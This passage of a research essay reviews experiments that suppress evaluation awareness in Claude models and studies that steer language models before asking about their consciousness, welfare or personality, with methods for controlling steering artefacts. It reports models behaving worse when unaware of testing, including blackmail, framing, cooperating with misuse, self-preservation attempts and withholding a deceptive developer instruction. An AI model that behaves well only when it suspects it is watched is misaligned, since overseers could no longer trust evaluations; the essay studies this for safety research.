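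Across all the conditions, fewer mentions of testing tended to go with more concerning behaviour, although the pattern was noisy. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test might cause both the mentions and the better behaviour, or that writing about the test might itself restrain the model. If the second explanation is right, suppression might have little effect on a questionnaire that allows only a number as an answer, because the model has no room to write about the test.

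### Weak prediction without steering

Steering forces an internal signal to change, so it doesn't show how much the signal's ordinary variation affects behaviour. To study that variation, Anthropic sampled ten unsteered responses from the early snapshot to each of the 100 honeypots. It used the early snapshot because the finished model mentioned testing so often that it left too few responses that didn't for analysis.

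The four features that had increased during training were modestly good at separating responses that mentioned a test from those that didn't. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misalignment weakly, though better than chance. Predictions from the prompts alone were weaker still. Anthropic concludes that the features explain only a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour.

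This finding is compatible with a larger effect under steering. Honeypots are all artificial in similar ways, and if nearly all of them activate the features strongly, the activations vary too little to predict much. But the finding means the steering results can't show how much awareness contributes to any particular response.

*Claude Sonnet 4.5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, also offers evidence from outside the steering experiments. He argues that evaluation awareness is not the main reason for the model's better results, because the model also improved on tests where it could not have known it was being evaluated. He still thinks awareness had some effect in many places.

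### Smaller effects in Claude Opus 4.5

In a passage Willison quotes from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, Anthropic declined to report full results for scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Haiku had often identified these scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in real ones.

Anthropic removed parts of Claude Opus 4.5's training that it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness, including all prompts that resembled honeypots. An early snapshot mentioned testing unprompted less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but by the end of training the rate had risen to a similar level. Anthropic thinks one cause may be that it trained the model to consider the motives behind a user's request, since testing is one possible motive.

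The steering experiments changed too, which makes it hard to compare the models:

| Model | Directions suppressed | Where and how strongly | Control directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10 SAE features, 4 contrasts | Strength tuned separately for each experiment | Random SAE features |
| Opus 4.5 | SAE features and 4 contrasts | Middle layer, 0.25 | Random SAE features |
| Opus 4.6 | 4 contrasts | All layers, 0.1 | Contrasts between neutral sentences |
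| Mythos Preview (early version) | 3 contrasts | All layers, 0.1 | Contrasts between neutral sentences |

The strengths are multiples of the average length of the activations at the middle layer. For the last three models, Anthropic chose roughly the highest strength that kept strange outputs negligible. A strength of 0.1 at every layer doesn't necessarily have a smaller effect than 0.25 at one layer, because the changes can add up across layers.

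In audits of Opus 4.5, suppressing evaluation awareness usually reduced mentions of testing and modestly increased misaligned behaviour. Steering with random features had similar but weaker effects, so Anthropic attributes some of the increase to the disturbance that any steering causes. In the staged scenarios, suppression did not change how often the model sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Suppression with some directions slightly increased blackmail, while steering with random features did not.

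In another test, the model received a developer's instruction to mislead users subtly in situations where doing so would probably harm them. Suppressing several of the directions made the model score worse, typically because it didn't tell users about the instruction, though it still didn't give them harmful advice. This test is closer to a self-report than most of these measurements because it concerns what the model discloses about its own instructions. In a test of sycophancy, suppression also made the model less forceful with users who were convinced of impossible things.

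These last two results are weak evidence of an audience effect. Opus 4.5 rarely mentioned being tested in either evaluation, some of the directions made it behave better, and random features sometimes changed the scores by as much as the chosen ones. Anthropic judged that awareness probably had no severe effect on the results. A study of self-reports could easily produce the same pattern, and a shift in the reports would then not be evidence that they depend on the audience.

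To check whether Opus 4.5 was hiding its abilities, Anthropic also suppressed the model's evaluation awareness during multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology. The scores did not change significantly. This suggests that the steering did not impair the model's ability to answer such questions, although it doesn't show that the model's judgement was equally unaffected.

### Recognition that remains after the mentions stop

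In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing the direction that contrasts testing with conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour in audits and reduced mentions of testing. The steered model behaved worse than unsteered Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but better than Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the other three contrasts had much smaller effects, as did suppressing neutral ones, such as a train arriving at a station versus leaving it.

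Cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts increased the most. Unrequested deception and attempts at self-preservation increased less. In the staged scenarios and the separate tests of deception and sycophancy, misalignment stayed near zero throughout.

The researchers then checked how much awareness the steering had removed. In blackmail scenarios, they sampled 50 tokens from each response and used an activation oracle to describe the activations at each token in words. If any of the 50 descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about being evaluated, they counted the response as showing awareness. Suppression nearly eliminated written mentions of testing. It also substantially reduced unverbalized awareness, but a fairly high proportion of responses still showed it.

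The counting rule makes the remaining level hard to interpret. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness at 2% of tokens, and the errors were independent, 64% of responses would contain at least one false report:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The true level of remaining awareness could therefore be much lower than measured. The rule can also hide a large reduction. If the share of tokens with a report of awareness fell from 10% to 2%, the share of responses counted as aware would fall only from 99% to 64%. Responses that did not mention testing often counted as aware too. As with Montoya and colleagues' model organisms, an absence of written mentions therefore doesn't prove that suppression has worked.

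### Suspicion as part of ordinary caution

A natural reading of the Opus 4.6 audits is that the model would cooperate with misuse more often outside tests. Anthropic accepts that this is possible, but also suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, it would do the same with real users, and suppression would remove a safeguard that operates in deployment. The steered model would then behave worse than the deployed one.

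thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, remarks that this shouldn't be very difficult to test. One approach would be to measure the signal during real attempts at misuse. If it were as strong there as in staged attempts, Anthropic's alternative would become more likely.

The same problem could affect self-reports. Users also ask chatbots what they value or whether they are conscious, and a model may suspect that such questions are meant to probe it, whoever asks them. Suppressing that suspicion would show how the model answers without it, which may differ from how it answers ordinary users.

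Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains an example of this kind of suspicion. In one audit, a simulated user who claimed to be an experienced meditator asked the model about its consciousness. The model answered as if the questions were sincere, but an activation verbalizer, a tool that summarises activations in ordinary language, described the conversation with phrases such as "sophisticated manipulation test". The suspicion was correct. The example shows that friendly questions about a model's inner life may register as a test even when nothing in the answers suggests it, but the researchers chose the conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common this is.

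Anthropic also measured how common evaluation awareness was in audits that did not openly mention evaluation. It found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and clear signs in 7.6%. In most of the clear cases, the model did not mention the test. For comparison, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and found unverbalized awareness in only seven, about 0.3%. Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in real situations with more at stake, which are more like the audits in which it found awareness.

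### From Mythos Preview to Sonnet 5

For the steering experiments on an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an automated process to write three new contrasts. The first was between agents that recognise a test and agents that don't. The second was between prompts that say someone is monitoring the outputs and prompts that say nobody is. The third was between agents that behave differently when observed and agents that don't.

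The monitoring contrast is the closest in this series to the audience in a self-report test, because it describes someone reading what the model writes. The third contrast is less suitable because it describes a way of behaving as well as a situation. Subtracting it could change the model's behaviour directly, whatever the model thought about its audience.

Suppressing each of the three made the model mention testing less and moderately increased misaligned behaviour in audits, mostly cooperation with misuse. The steered model still behaved better than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Deception scores rose slightly, but only because of small shifts in the grader's ratings, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10.

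Anthropic used the same three contrasts on Claude Opus 4.7. Suppression affected deception and the omission of important information slightly more than in previous models, but Anthropic called the effect modest.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that it seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest, but Anthropic considers the trend worth watching. A model that distinguishes tests more reliably has more opportunity to describe itself differently in them, though greater awareness doesn't necessarily mean that it will.

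OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published comparable steering experiments on their commercial models. OpenAI's closest work, a 2025 study with Apollo Research on covert behaviour, examined the models' written reasoning instead of steering their activations. It found causal evidence that awareness of being tested reduces covert actions. Almost all the evidence about suppression in commercial models therefore comes from one company testing its own products, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments without access to the models' activations.

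### Conduct and self-description

These experiments measured what models did and whether they wrote about being tested. The same system cards include interviews with models about their own welfare, but the suppression experiments did not use such questions, so they can't show whether a model would describe itself differently if it didn't recognise a test.

These results raise a problem for the proposed method, which assumes that the model has the same traits in both conditions and that only its description of them might change. Suppose a researcher asks Sonnet 4.5 whether it would delete evidence to protect itself, and it says no both with and without steering. Without steering, the answer would be true in the honeypots, because the model took no misaligned action in 100 scenarios. Under the most effective steering, it would be false in eight or nine of them. Because the self-report stayed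 the same, the method would miss that the model's conduct depends on evaluation awareness.

The opposite result could mislead too. If the steered model admitted that it might delete the evidence, a researcher could conclude that it had been trying to make a good impression during the test. But each answer might accurately describe how the model behaves in the condition where it gave that answer.

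A researcher should therefore measure behavior and self-reports under the same steering. To test a claim about honesty, the researcher would ask the model how often it would mislead a user and then count how often it does, both with and without suppression. If the behavior changed but the self-report didn't, the report would be true in at most one of the two conditions. If both changed together, the model might be describing itself accurately in each condition.

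Even this would not show how the model behaves in deployment, since a model may behave differently when steered. Researchers could check its self-reports without steering by using records of ordinary use, such as the Claude Code conversations in which Mythos Preview almost never showed awareness of a test. These records would rarely include a chance to destroy evidence, but they would often show whether a model admits its mistakes or agrees too readily with users, and researchers could compare that behavior with what the model says about itself.

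## Experiments that steer a model and then ask it about itself

No published study appears to have suppressed an evaluation-awareness direction and then scored a personality questionnaire, a statement of values or a welfare interview. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) intervenes on written mentions of being tested, but it studies how these mentions relate to refusing requests, not how the model describes itself. Anthropic also kept its suppression experiments separate from its welfare interviews.

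The closest evidence comes from researchers who steered something other than the sense of being tested, such as deception, refusal or a personality trait, and then asked the model about itself. They often asked about consciousness, which makes the results hard to apply to questions about agreeableness or honesty, because developers often train models to deny being conscious and nobody can check whether the denial is true.

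### Suppressing deception features

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, began with a prompt that makes models claim to have experiences. The prompt doesn't mention consciousness, but tells the model to focus on its own focus, feed its output back into its input, and avoid abstract, third-person explanations. After the model responded, the researchers asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was.

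The researchers ran this 50 times on each of seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported an experience in 66% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96%, and the other five in all of them. In the control conditions, the model wrote about Roman history, generated ideas about consciousness, or went straight to the question. Six of the models then reported an experience in at most 2% of trials. Claude 4 Opus reported one in 100% of trials when it went straight to the question, 82% after writing about Roman history and 22% after generating ideas about consciousness. The researchers suggest that mentioning consciousness triggers a disclaimer the model learned in training. The main prompt may also have discouraged that disclaimer, because it ruled out third-person explanations and the control prompts did not.

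The steering experiment used Llama 3.3 70B and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features supplied by Goodfire, with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the self-referential prompt, the researchers asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told the model to answer honestly. Suppressing any of six features made it say yes almost every time, and amplifying them made it say yes far less often. The researchers then steered with two to four features at once. Llama affirmed that it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials under suppression and 16% of 50 trials under amplification.

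If the model's claims of experience were a performance, suppressing its roleplay features should have made them rarer. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that the model may be roleplaying when it denies experience, and that the features control honesty. To test this, they steered the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A judge model rated 44% of answers truthful when the features were suppressed and 20% when they were amplified. Suppression produced more truthful answers in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

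They also checked whether suppression simply loosens everything that safety training discourages. They ran 20 trials on each of five discouraged topics and had a judge rate the responses from 1 to 5, where a higher score means more objectionable content:

| Topic | Features suppressed | Features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Sexual content | 1.05 | 1.05 |
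| Politics | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| Self-harm | 1.00 | 1.10 |

### Honesty or a trained style of answering

The features might instead control a trained style of denial, or a readiness to agree, and have no special connection with the truth about the model. The results on discouraged topics are evidence against the broadest version of this explanation, because the ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale under suppression, with plenty of room to rise. But a model's refusal to write violent content could be much harder to change than a stock sentence about lacking consciousness, so the features might still have a narrower effect on trained denials. Toxicity also rose by about a point under amplification, which suggests that the features affect more than honesty.

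A general tendency to say yes is a less likely explanation, because when Berg and colleagues repeated the steering after each control prompt, Llama reported no experience in 20 trials under either suppression or amplification. This result is also a problem for the honesty reading. If suppressing deception stops the model from lying about its experience, it is unclear why the model would still deny having any after a control prompt, such as one for an essay on Rome. The researchers answer that self-reference puts the model into a state in which it either has experiences or simulates them. That could be right, but the 96% would then depend on the prompt as much as on the features.

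The TruthfulQA result is also weaker than it looks. It compares two steered versions of Llama, so it doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful than usual or amplification made it less truthful. Even under suppression, the judge rated more than half of the answers untruthful, so the result gives little reason to trust a particular "yes" from the model.

The paper describes no test with unrelated features. This is a serious gap because Nguyen and colleagues, steering the same model, found that a feature for cutesy text worked almost as well as the best relevant one. Suppression and amplification had opposite effects, which makes random disturbance a less likely explanation, but an unrelated direction could also push answers one way when added and the other when subtracted.

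Berg and colleagues say they can't rule out a partial weakening of training, and that they would need base models to settle the matter. They also note that a model might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as roleplay, in which case suppressing roleplay features would leave the imitation in place.

Their experiment has the same basic design as the proposed self-report test, but it changes features related to how the speaker is behaving (deception and roleplay) rather than a direction related to who is judging (evaluation awareness). It was not meant to remove the model's sense of an audience, so the jump from 16% to 96% is not evidence that the model's claims depend on one.

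### Checking whether a denial is sincere

If models were hiding a belief that they are conscious, their activations might show some sign of it. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, looked for such a sign in Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with between 0.6 and 120 billion parameters. They asked each model about its own experiences, those of language models in general and those of humans. They also asked every question in a negated form.

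The researchers then trained classifiers to read from the activations which answer the model treated as true, regardless of what it was about to write. This required examples in which the model's written answer differed from the one it treated as true. In some, they told the model always to answer "Yes" or always to answer "No". In others, they asked about knowledge that models probably have but tend to deny, such as how to make weapons. The most reliable classifier used logistic regression. On new questions about hacking and fraud, it classified Qwen's denials of knowledge as untruthful.

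On consciousness, the same classifier mostly agreed with the denials. The table gives the average probability of "Yes" in the model's answer and in the classifier's reading, with an ordinary prompt and with a self-referential one similar to Berg's:

| Model and prompt | Humans: answer | Humans: classifier | Itself: answer | Itself: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
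| Qwen3 32B, self-referential | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, self-referential | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

As in Berg's experiment, the self-referential prompt made the models more likely to answer yes to questions about themselves. Kaiser and Enderby found that much of the rise came from a few questions, such as whether the model can attend to its own mental states. But the prompt also made both models much less confident that humans are conscious, so part of the rise may be a drift toward the middle rather than a change in how the models represent themselves. The classifier's readings for the models hardly rose, while its readings for humans fell sharply, so the classifier may be less reliable under this prompt.

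Kaiser and Enderby, who did not steer any model, report results that seem to conflict with Berg's. They suggest that suppressing deception features may change what the model believes, so that it represents itself as conscious, rather than stop it from lying. Both the unsteered "no" and the steered "yes" would then be sincere, so sincerity would not show which was accurate. A LessWrong discussion, *claude and performative uncertainty*, also lists more ordinary explanations, including that the studies used different models and that the features or classifiers were inaccurate.

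Kaiser and Enderby propose combining the two methods by running truth classifiers on a steered model. This would also be useful for questions about values. If suppressing evaluation awareness lowered a model's agreeableness rating but did not change the classifier's reading, that would suggest a change in how the model presents itself. Researchers would first have to show that a classifier trained on ordinary activations still works on steered ones.

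### Changes that spread beyond the self

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, came closer to the questionnaire part of the proposed test. They used three instruction-trained models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. In one condition, they removed a direction linked to refusing harmful requests. In another, they added a "consciousness vector", the direction along which a model's agreement that it is conscious increases. They then asked the models how far various entities, including themselves, have minds, on a scale from 0 to 10:

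| Entity | Unsteered | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added | Human respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

Removing the refusal direction more than doubled the models' ratings of their own minds. This supports the idea that safety training suppresses models' claims to have minds. It also makes it less reassuring that Berg found no general loosening, although the models and directions were different. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect. The rise under the consciousness vector is less informative, because that vector was chosen for tracking agreement with "I am conscious" and should therefore increase that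 agreement.

Steering seems to have changed how readily the models attribute minds to anything that isn't human. The steered models found more mind in technology, where the unsteered average had almost exactly matched the human one. That increase would be hard to explain if steering had only freed the models to be candid about themselves. In every condition, the models' ratings of themselves did not differ significantly from their ratings of chatbots. A researcher who asked only about the model itself would have missed the change in how it rated other things. A test of agreeableness could take the same precaution by having the steered model rate other people and other chatbots too.

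Kim and colleagues also gave the models 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of Americans. Both interventions brought the answers closer to human ones, and the consciousness vector had the larger effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, belief in life after death rose from −0.73 to 0.53 with the vector, against a human average of 0.61. The models' sense of control over their lives rose from 0.10 to 0.46, against 0.54. The researchers describe this as restoring human-like beliefs, which fits the direction of change, but being closer to human answers doesn't make these better self-reports. A language model that claims about as much control over its life as the average American is probably less accurate than one that claims little.

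Removing the refusal direction did not significantly change accuracy on general knowledge questions or on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. So a steered model can describe itself very differently while keeping its abilities, and checking accuracy alone won't show whether an intervention has disturbed a self-report.

### Where the answers come from

On Berg's interpretation, training added the model's denial of consciousness, and suppression might remove it. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced such statements through the training of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The standard denial was almost absent from the huge collections of text used in early training but common in the small sets of example dialogues used later. Those dialogues made it normal for the model to speak as an AI. Training on preferred answers then suppressed most of the remaining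 claims to have experiences.

The models also lost their trained self-description easily. When Šekrst left out the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak, they largely went back to behaving like base models. This changed their self-descriptions more than any rewording of the questions did. All the models had between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, so a large commercial model with far more training might keep its self-description more reliably.

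Šekrst argues that a model's statement about itself is evidence only if it refers to that model and depends on the state it reports. By this standard, a denial of consciousness that developers trained into a model is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. The same applies to the model's answer after steering removes the denial, because that answer may also be learned, from earlier training on people's descriptions of their own experiences.

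This objection applies more to some self-reports than to others. *Don't Ask* steered models along a probe for a concept, such as wellbeing, while they rated themselves on it. The rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. This is some evidence that numerical self-ratings depend on internal states. However, the steering acted on the answer as well as the preceding conversation, so the experiment can't show whether it changed the state being reported or changed the report directly.

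Personality steering has similar limits. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering along a trait direction changed which of two self-descriptions a model chose. When the prompt also described an extroverted character, the effect disappeared and the model followed the description. Asking a model to answer a questionnaire as if it were human, as Speed did, might likewise mask an effect of suppressing its sense of being tested. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that methods that retrained a model for a trait did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but less well on open-ended responses to everyday situations. A model's ratings may therefore shift much more than its behavior.

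### Welfare interviews and their internal checks

Anthropic asks its models about themselves to find out whether they have interests that deserve attention. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, it interviewed three instances of the model. One had no background information, while the others had seen drafts of the system card, Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, or both. All three suggested that they deserved some moral weight. In a separate investigation, the model put the probability that it was conscious at 15–20% under a variety of prompts, but expressed uncertainty about where this estimate came from and whether it was valid. This consistency would fit a stable self-description and a trained answer equally well.

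For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic automated the process by having Opus 4.6 conduct about 50 interviews on each of 17 topics, such as the model's lack of long-term memory. Opus 4.6 varied its style and sometimes asked leading questions. Mythos Preview rated its feelings about its situation as mildly negative in 43.2% of answers, neutral in 20.9% and mildly positive in 33.8%. It was consistently negative about abusive users and about having no say in its own training. In some negative answers, it expressed concern that feature steering affects its behaviour, so steering it during an interview would alter part of what the interview was about.

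Varying the interviewer is a limited test of whether a model's self-reports depend on its audience. Mythos Preview gave more consistent answers than earlier models and was harder to lead, although leading questions still swayed it somewhat. But every interviewer asked about the model's welfare. If the model adjusts its answers for anyone who seems to be assessing it, that could explain why they were consistent.

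Anthropic notes that such self-reports can mislead because the model may repeat phrases from its training data, express whatever feelings training rewarded, or follow the framing of the question. Opus 4.6 opened 54% of its answers to one set of questions about its circumstances with the same five words, which gives some grounds for this worry. No five-word phrase appeared in more than 8% of Mythos Preview's answers. More varied wording makes recitation less likely, but a model can also vary how it words a view that training rewarded.

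In interviews, Mythos Preview's answers included concerns that Anthropic's training had made its self-reports invalid, and they often hedged at length about whether anyone should trust those reports. Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that assessed the model, found consistent requests in its answers for a reduced tendency to hedge. The doubts may be sound, but they are self-reports too, and a developer could train a model to express them. Anthropic acknowledges that it can shape what Claude says and even believes about its own welfare.

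To get evidence beyond the model's words, Anthropic used probes for emotion concepts, built from activations on invented stories about characters with particular feelings. When Mythos Preview described its circumstances, the probe readings correlated with the emotions that a judge model found in its answers. Anthropic treats this as modest evidence that both measures track something real. Some agreement is expected anyway, because a reading taken just before an answer predicts the emotional tone of the text that follows. The same match might appear if the model were only playing a part. The probes also respond to emotions in any character, including the user, and Anthropic does not take them as evidence for or against experience.

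During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes calculated the right answer to a problem but kept writing a wrong one that training had mistakenly rewarded. In one example, it worked out that an area was 24, repeatedly wrote 48, and said a demon had possessed it. Anthropic found that a feature for panic and anxiety was active in such episodes. The feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning where the model expressed no distress, so its activity does not confirm that an expression of distress is accurate.

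Researchers should find internal readings like these worth taking during a suppression experiment, but could not use them to decide which self-report to believe. Suppose suppression lowered Opus 4.6's estimate of the probability that it is conscious from 15–20% to 5%. The model might have given the higher figure because its interviewers seemed to care about its welfare, or the steering might have strengthened a trained denial, which would make 5% the less considered answer. Emotion probe readings might change along with the estimate under either explanation. Researchers can check a model's claims about its conduct against what it does, but they have no such check for its claims about consciousness.

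## Other reasons a steered self-report could change

If suppression lowers a model's agreeableness rating from 4.7 to 3.9, the model may have been flattering an examiner, but at least four other explanations would also explain the drop. The steering may have disturbed the model in a way unrelated to tests. The steering direction may have carried another concept, such as eagerness to please, along with the sense of being tested. Steering away from "evaluator" may have led the model to adapt its answer to a different listener, the user. Or the direction may represent an announcement that a test is taking place, rather than the model's own recognition of one. Researchers have a control for each of these explanations, but no control fully rules one out.

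### Answers that drift toward the middle

A strong push of almost any kind can make a model less sure of its answers, and on a five-point scale an unsure model may give ratings closer to 3. Suppose that steering replaces a share *λ* of every answer with the middle of the scale:

steered rating = (1 − *λ*) × original rating + *λ* × 3

If *λ* is 0.47, an agreeableness rating of 4.7 falls to 3.9, and a neuroticism rating of 2.1 rises to 2.5. The model looks less agreeable and more anxious, as it would if it had stopped trying to impress anyone. Flattering answers tend to lie near the ends of the scale, so a general loss of confidence, which pulls ratings toward the middle, looks the same as a drop in self-flattery.

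On yes-or-no questions, the same disturbance pushes the probabilities of the two answers closer together, so a model that normally answers "no" will say "yes" more often. Researchers noticed this in experiments on introspection, where they add the direction for some concept to a model's activations and ask whether it detects an injected thought. *Introspection or confusion?* reports that in Mistral 22B and in smaller Qwen and Llama models, steering changed the answers to an unrelated control question in the same pattern as the answers about injected thoughts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) used control questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" and found that a general shift toward "yes" explained the whole effect in small open models.

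Larger models may be less prone to this. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), injecting concepts into Claude Opus 4.1 did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions it normally answered "no", although very strong steering made its answers incoherent. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Godet, who had raised the concern about a shift toward "yes", later found that a model could still detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers. So disturbance doesn't explain every effect of steering, but researchers have to check for it in the model and at the steering strength they use.

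The choice of control question matters a great deal. *Latent Introspection* (2026) measured how much an injected concept changed the probability of "yes" for several kinds of question. The probability changed by less than 0.2% for questions with an obvious answer, by up to 8.0% for ambiguous ones, and by up to 25.8% for questions the model often gets wrong. It changed by up to 39.1% for introspection questions, but in several conditions it changed more for the questions the model often gets wrong.

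A researcher who checked a steered model only with questions like "Is Paris in France?" would therefore conclude that the steering was harmless. "I make friends easily" has no settled answer for a language model, so it is more like the ambiguous and confusing questions than the obvious ones. Better control questions would be about as uncertain as the self-report items. The researcher could ask the model to rate a typical nurse or a typical teenager, or to rate itself on statements it endorses strongly but that aren't flattering, such as "I tend to answer in full sentences". If the model's agreement with that statement also falls from 4.7 to 3.9, modesty doesn't explain the fall in agreeableness well.

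The researcher could then subtract the average shift on the control items from the shift on the self-report. This would not correct for a disturbance that mainly affects questions about the model itself. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a steered model said "yes" at most 12–16% of the time when asked an absurd question, whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. It also sometimes affirmed false claims about its own internal states, more often when the claims were plausible. Steering may disturb what a model says about its internal states more than what it says about other subjects.

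### Giving every direction the same dose

Besides asking control questions while steering with the same direction, a researcher can ask the original question while steering with a control direction. If suppressing evaluation awareness lowers the agreeableness rating by 0.8 and a meaningless direction lowers it by 0.7, most of the drop is unrelated to evaluation awareness.

For this comparison to be fair, the two directions have to disturb the model equally. Researchers often give them the same length, as Anthropic did with its random features and some of its chosen directions. But vectors of the same length can disturb the model by very different amounts, because later layers may respond strongly to one direction and barely to another.

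*SteerCheck* matches directions by how much they alter unrelated text. For each next token, the unsteered model gives every option a probability *p*, and the steered model gives it a probability *q*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

KL = Σ *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

The divergence is zero when steering changes nothing. If a model was evenly split between two next words and steering made it favour one of them by 71% to 29%, the divergence would be about 0.10. The researchers measured the divergence on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour under study, and adjusted the strength of every direction until the divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11. They did this without looking at the behaviour, so they could not tune the strength to get the result they wanted.

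They then examined a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. The test had 128 items, each with two possible answers, and the researchers measured how far steering changed the difference between the logits of the two answers. The average change was 4.23. They compared it with 960 control directions of three kinds:

| Control directions | Share with a cosine above 0.5 to the real direction | Effect that 95% of them stayed below | Number with a larger effect than the real direction |
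|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random, within the model's eight main patterns of activation | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-randomized | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The purely random directions are the usual control, but they are a weak one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and here the random directions' cosines with the real direction had a standard deviation of only 0.014. A larger effect than theirs shows that the real direction does more than an arbitrary push, but many other directions would also pass that test. The random directions still had an average effect of 1.12, more than a quarter of the real direction's, so an experiment on self-reports without this control could mistake a change of that size for a finding.

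### Scrambled directions that remain similar

Sign-randomized directions are a harder test. They are computed from the real contrastive pairs, but with the subtraction reversed at random, which should leave them without a consistent meaning. The content-free directions in Noël's study were made the same way.

In practice, a quarter of these directions still had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. If the difference within every pair lies mostly along one line, reversing some of the differences cancels only part of the total, and what remains lies along the same line. Using more pairs doesn't help, because this remainder and everything else in the average shrink at the same rate.

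A researcher can estimate the problem in advance. Write *gᵢ* for the difference in activations within pair *i* and *d* for the real direction:

*A* = √(average of (*gᵢ* · *d*)²) ÷ √(average of ‖*gᵢ*‖²)

*A* is close to 1 when nearly all of each difference lies along the real direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the differences were (4, 3) and (2, 5), it is 0.96. For the Qwen direction it was 0.61, and the cosines of the sign-randomized directions had a standard deviation of 0.58, close to what *A* predicts. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, simulations gave standard deviations between 0.44 and 0.92. The calculation needs only the stored activations, so anyone who uses this control can report it with almost no extra work.

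Before seeing the results, the researchers decided that the real direction would pass only if it beat all three kinds of control at the 1% level, both on its average effect and on the items where it worked worst. It failed on both measures. On average effect, it beat the first two kinds but not the sign-randomized directions (adjusted *p* = 0.016), and on the worst items it beat none of the three. However, the four sign-randomized directions that outdid it all had cosines above 0.80 with it, so they were closer to copies of it than to meaningless alternatives. The researchers conclude that they failed to establish that the effect is specific, not that they showed it isn't. They also don't know how often their test on the worst items would miss a real effect.

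It is possible to pass the full test. A direction for continuing English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a direction for less toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these passes held under a small departure from the assumption that the two sides of each pair are interchangeable under chance.

*SteerCheck* also found that directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real direction had 73% of its effect, and those with a similarity of about 0.5 had 85%. Noël's directions for being tested had an average cosine similarity of 0.37 to each other when their framings differed. If the same pattern held for them, two directions built from quite differently worded descriptions of a test could lower a self-report by similar amounts, and it would be hard to tell from the drop which description had mattered.

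That inference goes well beyond the data. The comparison between similarity and effect covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the researchers made it after seeing the main results. Matching the KL divergence is also an imperfect control, because two directions that change the model's recipes and weather reports by the same amount may change its self-descriptions by different amounts if one of them affects how the model represents the speaker. Adding neutral questions about the model to the matching prompts would reduce this problem, but the researcher would have to be sure that those questions don't also lead the model to describe itself too favourably.

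### Opposing the user or correcting the facts

The next part of *SteerCheck* shows how a direction can pass every comparison with random ones and still have the wrong label. For each of 64 facts, the researchers wrote one prompt in which the user had the fact wrong and one in which the user had it right. They steered two models with their anti-sycophancy directions and scored the answers in two ways.

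When the user was wrong, steering raised the score for the correct answer in all four combinations of model and scoring method. When the user was right, it lowered that score in three of the four. Testing only cases where the user was wrong would have made the steering look successful. The direction seems to have made the models oppose the user regardless of the facts. One possible reason is that in the pairs used to build the Qwen direction, the preferred answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes".

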